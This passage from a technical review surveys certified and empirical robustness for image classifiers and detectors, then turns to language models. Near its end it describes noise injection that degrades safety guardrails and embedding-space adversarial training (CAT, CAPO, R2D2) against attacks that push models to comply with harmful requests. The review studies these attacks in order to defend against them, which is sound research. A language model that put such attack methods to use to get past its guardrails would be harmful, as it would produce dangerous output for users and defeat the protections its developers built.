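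LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the channel and may flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. In a CIFAR-10 test, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions.

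The table gives the ImageNet results that Hu and colleagues report. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. The results at the two radii come from separately trained models, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
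|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a gain over earlier work of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. At the smaller radius, however, BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's advantage there is mainly in clean accuracy. LipNeXt's training time is also competitive because its simpler operations allow low-precision arithmetic. An epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 for BRONet.

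#### More parameters and more data

Hu and colleagues studied scaling on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy was 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels, 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Each doubling of the width quadrupled the number of parameters and added three to four points, with no sign of a plateau up to one billion parameters. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave no further gain.

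On CIFAR-10, larger networks need more data to benefit from their size. Without extra images, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. Adding diffusion-generated images to the larger network's training set raised these accuracies to 79.2% and 54.9%, and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, with the largest gain at 108/255.

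According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5 points each time the number of training images doubles. If that rate held, a gain of 20 points would require 16 times as many images. More data therefore helps, but each further gain of the same size requires more additional images than the last, as in adversarial training.

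#### Errors in the certificates themselves

A Lipschitz certificate is only as reliable as the value of $L$ and the program that uses it. The power method approaches a layer's largest stretching factor from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though many of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

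Low-precision arithmetic is a related concern for LipNeXt because the proof assumes exact orthogonality. If each of 32 layers stretched its input by 0.4% more than intended, the true Lipschitz constant would be about 1.14 and every certified radius would be 14% too large. Nobody has shown that this happens.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues combine a pretrained image encoder with a simple classifier and report 45.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, in under 3 minutes per image. The classifier's certificate is exact, but they estimate the encoder's local Lipschitz constant statistically. An estimate is not enough to guarantee robustness, because if it is too low for some image, that image's certificate may be false. Their figures are therefore not strictly comparable with proven ones.

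### Comparing the guarantees

On ImageNet at L2 radius 1, Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network has 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy, against 41.0% and 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Neither used additional training images, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and randomized smoothing leads by a wide margin even though its result is seven years older. Carlini and colleagues reach 54.3% certified accuracy, but they use additional data.

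Randomized smoothing also leads at 36/255, or about 0.14, although its published results use other radii. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers all smaller perturbations, so Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy at 0.14 is at least the 49% they report at 0.5. LipNeXt has 41.2% at 0.14.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Without additional data, SmoothAdv certifies 57.6% at radius 0.5, while the better LipNeXt model certifies 45.9% at 108/255 (0.42), so SmoothAdv is ahead even though its radius is larger. At 36/255 (0.14), LipNeXt certifies 73.2%. SmoothAdv's figure there must lie between its 67.4% at radius 0.25 and its clean accuracy of 75.6%, so either method could be ahead. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 85.0%, which makes it more attractive if only small perturbations matter.

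Lipschitz-bounded networks have two advantages that these percentages don't reflect. They certify an image in one run of the network, and their guarantee is certain apart from numerical errors. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes randomized smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance would take many more noisy copies. The second claim seems overstated. In the example with 99,000 "cat" answers out of 100,000, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the certified radius by only about 1%, with no additional copies. The more serious drawback of randomized smoothing is the number of runs it needs per image.

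#### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

Comparisons with adversarial training are often unfair because the norms differ. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows L2 perturbations of up to 1.74. On ImageNet, the usual L∞ limit of 4/255 allows L2 perturbations of up to about 6.1. An L2 certificate of radius 1 covers only a small part of those perturbations, and by itself guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes smaller than one 8-bit step.

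The L2 results of Rice and colleagues are a better match. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 71.6% robust accuracy at radius 128/255, about 0.5, when they stopped training at the best moment. SmoothAdv certifies 57.6% at that radius, also without additional data. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy may be lower than 71.6%, because an attack can miss errors, and SmoothAdv's may be higher than 57.6%, because certification can underestimate robustness. The 14-point difference is therefore an upper estimate of how much more robust the adversarially trained network is.

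On ImageNet the order is reversed. Rice and colleagues measured at most 37.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network at an L2 limit of 76/255, or about 0.3. The network of Cohen and colleagues, trained only with noise and combined with a vote, has a guarantee for 49% of images at a limit of 0.5. The two networks differ in their training, and a stronger adversarially trained network might well do better than 37.0%.

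## Why clean accuracy falls, and when it does not

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unmodified images less accurately than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network has 87% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. Researchers have offered three explanations. Accuracy and robustness may conflict because the features that make a classifier accurate are also easy to manipulate. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but the training methods do not find it. Or the network may have too few training examples or parameters to learn the smoother function well. These explanations are compatible, and each seems to matter more on some datasets than on others.

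### Accurate but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

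With $d=10{,}000$ and $η = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03\,y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average then has mean $-0.03\,y$, and its sign is correct only 0.13% of the time. The same attack hardly changes $x_1$, which would have to move by 1 to reach zero.

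A more complicated classifier cannot avoid the problem. Suppose that it has 99% clean accuracy. Since $x_1$ is wrong in 5% of cases, the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those, so it must follow the weak features against $x_1$ at least 80% of the time. Now take an example in which $x_1$ is right, and let the attacker shift the weak features by 2η. The result has exactly the same distribution as an example of the other class in which $x_1$ is wrong, so the classifier assigns it to that other class at least 80% of the time. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. In general, if $x_1$ is right with probability $p$ and the clean error rate is $e$, robust accuracy is at most

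$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution, while ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it follows from the data distribution.

The same mechanism was tested in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features whose correlation fell below a threshold. Adding weaker features to an ordinary classifier raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results support the explanation for linear classifiers on digits, but they don't show how much of the 8-point loss on CIFAR-10 comes from fragile features.

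### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write robust error as a sum:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 40.3%, for a total of 53.0%.

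This equation holds for every classifier and does not imply that its two terms conflict, since both could be zero. Zhang and colleagues show that the terms can conflict, using a line from 0 to 1 divided into segments of length ε with alternating labels. The correct rule has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. But the attacker in this example can move an input to a point with a different correct label. The example applies to photographs only if the usual ε is large enough to change a photograph's correct label.

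Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The first term asks for the correct label on the clean image. The second, which does not use the label, asks for the same output everywhere nearby. The search for δ starts at a tiny random offset, because at the clean image itself the two outputs agree and there is no gradient to follow.

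The TRADES loss is the stability-training loss with a search for the worst perturbation in place of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with stability training, it had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With TRADES at 1/λ = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and accuracy under attack was 49.14%. They did not match the strengths of the two penalties, but the size of the difference is consistent with the geometric argument that random noise rarely points in the worst direction.

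Changing λ changes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The table gives some of the published results, with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | MNIST: clean | MNIST: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
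| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As 1/λ rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.4 gains 15 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains 1 point and loses 2.1. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

### How far apart the classes are

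If images of different classes were closer together than 2ε, some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Twice the usual ε |
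|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All the distances are larger than 2ε, so Zhang and colleagues' alternating segments are a poor model of these datasets.

Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest point of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image of a ship is at distance 0 from the ships and at least $2r$ from everything else. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the ships and more than $r$ from the rest, so the answer stays the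 same. Each distance also varies smoothly with the input, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

However, this classifier needs the distance to every possible ship, including those in the test set. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels, which is inaccurate on photographs. Images with different labels would still be separated if the labels were random, apart from near-duplicates, but nobody could then predict the labels of new images.

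Even samples from Tsipras and colleagues' construction would pass the distance test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples of opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack needs to change each feature by only 0.06. A classifier can therefore be both robust and accurate on any realistic finite set of these examples, but not on new ones. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the underlying distribution is not separated, because its Gaussian features overlap, but distances within a finite sample would not reveal this. They acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution of images.

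Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a better reason to believe that an accurate and robust classifier exists: people recognise photographs accurately and do not notice the perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human performance would show that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can gain the last few percentage points.

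### Smooth networks can represent any boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not reduce the range of classifiers that a network can represent. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing all its scores by $L$ gives a constant of 1 and leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also prove that for two classes, any boundary between closed regions is the boundary of some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as the signed distance to that boundary. In their experiments, a network with a constant of 1 learned a nearly fractal boundary and fitted 99.96% of randomly labelled CIFAR-100 training images.

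This is little evidence of robustness, because the division also shrinks the margins. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a very intricate decision boundary, but the certified radius at an image can never exceed the image's distance from that boundary.

The loss function determines how a network uses its limited slope. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy, which for two classes gives

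$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

At τ = 1, the usual setting, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is only 1.2 times as large for an image misclassified by a margin of 0.2 as for one classified correctly by the same margin. Training therefore mostly enlarges the average margin and may leave a small group of images misclassified to do so. At τ = 50, the ratio is about 22,000, so training concentrates on the errors and gains little from enlarging margins that are already positive.

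In the limit of small τ, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified points. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap. In a toy example where each class consisted of a large and a small cluster, training at low τ ignored the small clusters. At high τ the network behaves much like an unconstrained one. It fits the training data closely, but there is less guarantee of good results on new images.

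With a suitable loss, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some of the poor clean accuracy in earlier work on Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore came from the loss's default temperature. But tuning the loss did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because different settings gave different balances of the two. LipNeXt showed the same trade-off on ImageNet, where training for a larger radius lowered clean accuracy considerably.

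### The loss appears on new images

These existence proofs do not show whether training can find the classifier from the available examples. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images for several methods. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The last column is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant near the test images, found by a similar search.

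| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, test images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

The adversarially trained network classified nearly all clean training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack, so it had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the training set. Most of the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. The network trained with a gradient penalty was about as smooth as the adversarially trained one but had half the robust accuracy, probably because its margins were smaller. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of the four.

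If poor generalisation is the cause, standard remedies for overfitting should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with 1/λ = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so about half of the original gap remained. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.43%, still more than 7 points below ordinary training. So overfitting that dropout can correct explains much of the loss on SVHN but little of it on CIFAR-10.

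#### Why correct extra data can do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how training on perturbed inputs can reduce clean accuracy even if all those inputs are labelled correctly and a perfect model exists. Suppose a linear model must learn the function $x_1+x_3$ from the single example (0, 0, 1) with label 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and training finds the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Its only error is a weight of 0 instead of 1 on $x_1$.

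Suppose we now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on $x_1$ is closer to its correct value, but the weight on $x_2$ is now 0.5 when it should be 0. If $x_1$ has a variance of 1 in the test data and $x_2$ a variance of 10, both with mean zero and uncorrelated, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

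The harm comes from selecting among the functions that fit the training data by a rule that does not depend on how the inputs vary in practice. With enough examples, only the correct weights fit, and the harm disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. This counts against fragile features being the only cause of the lost accuracy, since the loss they cause would remain with unlimited data.

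#### Using unlabelled images

Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network, trained on the labelled images, first assigns labels to a large set of unlabelled ones. A second network then trains on clean and perturbed versions of both sets. They prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is never higher than the first model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

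They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

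The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 96.4%. Adversarial training reached 91.8% with the same images, so its clean loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. In later results on RobustBench, the leading network, trained with synthetic images, has a clean accuracy only about one point below that of the ordinary network on the list. Lack of data therefore seems to account for most of the clean loss on CIFAR-10 at this ε, although the networks also became larger. The predicted ceiling for robust accuracy remains near 90%.

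### How many parameters smoothness needs

Capacity matters more when networks are small. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with TRADES at 1/λ = 6. The smaller one reached 97.54% clean accuracy, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. It reached only 97.50% on the training images, so it could not fit even those. The larger network reached 99.59% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 99.51% from ordinary training, and was also more robust.

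Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a general relation between size and smoothness. Fitting $n$ examples takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of input elements. For a network with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 50,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55 to fit the data. With 10 million parameters the minimum falls to about 4, and with 154 million to about 1. For ImageNet, a minimum of about 1 would require about 193 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

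The formula follows from a counting argument. The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. The probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the random part of $n$ labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If the weights are not extremely large, a family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so we can expect one of them to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

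The result therefore concerns networks that fit the noise in their labels. A smaller smooth network can leave the noise unfitted, which lowers its accuracy on the training data but not necessarily on new images. The parameter count is necessary but not sufficient, so a network of that size may still be fragile. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the result from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

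The assumption about the data matters a lot. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that order $n$ parameters may be enough for general distributions. For arbitrary data, the corresponding lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$. This is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it rules out almost nothing. Photographs probably lie between these cases, because their pixels are strongly correlated and vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways.

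More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robustness on new examples. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels, measured as squared error, and let $\hat R$ be the clean training loss. For a perturbation size ρ, they prove that the robust loss on new examples exceeds the robust training loss by at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2=0.25$, the network fits the training labels exactly, and $L\rho=0.2$. The robust training loss is then at most 0.04, but the robust loss on new examples is at least 0.25, because no predictor can predict the noise. A smooth fit to noisy labels can therefore have a low robust loss on the training data and a high one on new data. More and colleagues also report that the $n^{1/d}$ order of the Lipschitz bound stays the same when they consider all functions in the class, but depends on the perturbation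 size when they consider only functions with small error. These results concern orders of magnitude and don't predict the clean accuracy of any particular network.

### Where smoothing is free or helps

Smoothing can raise clean accuracy when it provides information that the training set lacks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on a small part of the data, especially on MNIST. With few examples, an ordinary network has not learned that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. As they added examples, the benefit disappeared, and then adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Mixing clean images into the batches did not prevent this drop.

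Whether clean accuracy falls also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under a grid search over such transformations from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Training on a single random transformation did nearly as well, with 67.7% and 95.1%. Random sampling works here because the transformations have only three dimensions, one for rotation and two for shifts, so a random draw often lands near a harmful combination. Objects in clean photographs also vary in angle and position, so the training helps on those images too.

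AdvProp, a training method for ImageNet classifiers, uses pixel-level adversarial examples mainly to improve clean accuracy rather than resistance to attacks. It trains one network on both clean and adversarial images but applies separate batch normalisation to each kind, so that the unusual statistics of the adversarial images do not distort how the network processes clean ones.

#### Smooth object detectors

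Measurements on object detection suggest that the drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD, a standard detector, using layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere except in the part that computes box positions, which they left unconstrained. A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the layers' outputs by fixed factors, which allows a larger constant. They tested both on Pascal VOC (20 kinds of everyday object), KITTI (cars, cyclists and pedestrians) and LARD (airport runways).

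The scores are mean average precision in per cent, with a detection counted as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. One attack raises the classification loss, and the other is designed to make detections disappear. The L2 limit was 3 for Pascal VOC and 1 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
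| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

On KITTI and LARD, SLipSSD was more robust than SSD without losing clean performance, but on Pascal VOC its clean performance was 13.6 points lower. The number of training images cannot explain the difference, since KITTI has only about 5,000 and Pascal VOC about 16,000. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on a dataset like Pascal VOC. They note that the constrained layers cannot start from pretrained weights, which may lower clean performance. Smoothness itself may therefore account for only part of the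 loss. Varying the temperature of the classification loss on Pascal VOC produced the same kind of trade-off curve that Béthune and colleagues found for classifiers.

Combining adversarial training with the Lipschitz constraint lowered the clean score by less than the sum of their separate reductions. On Pascal VOC, adversarial training alone lowered SSD's score from 78.7 to 64.1, about as much as the Lipschitz constraint did, while SLipSSD with adversarial training scored 61.2. At an L2 limit of 5, the combination did slightly worse than adversarially trained SSD on the two attacks used in training, but better on all four others. On one of those four, which changes the labels of detected objects, it scored 53.7 against 38.4.

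## Evidence from language models

Noise injection, adversarial training and Lipschitz penalties all assume that an input can change by a small amount. A language model's input is text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list). An attacker can replace, add or delete a token but cannot change it slightly. A single change can also alter the correct answer, as adding "not" often does. Text therefore has no counterpart to the limit of 8/255, below which a photograph almost certainly keeps its label.

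A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and its layers compute more vectors, called activations. These vectors can change by small amounts, so researchers apply the three methods to them. But hardly any of the points around an embedding correspond to text. For example, two token embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart, while the embedding-space training described below searches only within 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length of the starting point. A search from one token would never reach the other, so only experiments can show whether smoothing this small neighbourhood helps against real changes to the text.

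### Attention has no overall slope limit

As mentioned in the section on guarantees, the slope of attention has no upper limit over the whole input space. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for ordinary dot-product attention, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors from all positions. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors. The reason for the missing limit is already visible when each vector is a single number. In the simplest case, the output at position $i$ is

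$$\sum_j \frac{e^{x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i x_k}}\;x_j.$$

At $x_i=0$, all $N$ weights are equal, and the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ is the variance of the inputs plus $1/N$. With the three inputs 0, 100 and −100, the slope at the first position is about 6,667. Moving the first input from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to about 57.5. If the other two inputs were ten times larger, the slope would be about a hundred times larger.

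A real model has a finite vocabulary, so its inputs are bounded and, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, its Lipschitz constant is finite. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on this constant grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, so a guarantee based on them gets weaker for long prompts.

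### Random noise on the embeddings

The best-known use of noise is *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which adds noise to the embeddings during instruction fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. For a text of $L$ tokens, each embedded as $d$ numbers, it adds to every number a random value between −1 and 1 multiplied by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $\alpha$ sets the noise strength. The noise vector for the whole text has a length of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, regardless of the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 5$ and 100 tokens, this length is about 2.9, and each embedding moves by about 0.29.

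Jain and colleagues added noise to improve the model's answers. They measured the effect with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and the score is the share of comparisons in which it picks the newer model's answer. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, noise raised the score from 29.8% to 64.7%. The gain was 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points on three newer datasets and 13.8 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

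Some of the gain may come from NEFTune models writing longer answers, which the judges usually prefer. Jain and colleagues argue that length cannot explain all of it. The losses, which don't depend on a judge, suggest that the noise reduces overfitting. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the noise-trained model had a clearly higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset.

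These all measure average behaviour on ordinary prompts. Nobody seems to have published a test of NEFTune under attack, so its effect on worst-case behaviour is unknown. Jain and colleagues caution that further fine-tuning with noise may have weakened one chat model's ability to avoid toxic output.

The evidence is better for noise applied to the tokens themselves. The same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways, but software normally uses only one. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random splits reduced accuracy by 29.8% in a conventionally trained Llama model with about a billion parameters. Training with random splits improved robustness to random and adversarial perturbations and preserved accuracy. Unlike a noisy embedding, a different split is still a real input, and it encodes the same text, so the correct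 answer does not change.

Noise can also be added while the model is answering. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that noise in the activations made most of the tested models produce harmful answers more often. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes adding noise to the user's part of the prompt as a defence, by analogy with randomized smoothing. The two need not conflict, since combining several noisy runs can be more reliable than a single run. But a smoothing guarantee in embedding space would cover only small shifts of the vectors, and replacing a token usually moves its vector much further.

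### Adversarial training in embedding space

R2D2, an earlier form of adversarial training for language models, searches for token sequences that make a model comply with a harmful request. Each search takes 2,570 forward and backward passes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which take 20 passes. They report that their whole training run needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

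The training examples are harmful requests $x$, each with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The search looks for a small shift δ of the embeddings that makes the harmful answer likely. The weight update then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that shift. A model trained on this alone could learn to refuse everything. One version of the method, CAT, therefore also trains on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, compares the probabilities with those of the original model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far.

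Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against three attacks that change the text. CAT considerably increased every model's average robustness. One attack succeeded in 10% of cases against Zephyr-7B after CAT, compared with 40% against a related model trained with R2D2. The same attack still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT, but Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks after CAPO. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even an attack that never succeeded could have a true success rate of about 7%.

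The adversarial search itself seems to explain the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without perturbations, its robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. This suggests that robustness extends beyond the small neighbourhood used in training, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

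A single-step search gave about the same robustness and slightly worse performance on ordinary tasks. Single-step training did not collapse as it had in the image experiments, but this result covers only one model family, so a similar collapse could still occur elsewhere.

#### The cost on ordinary requests

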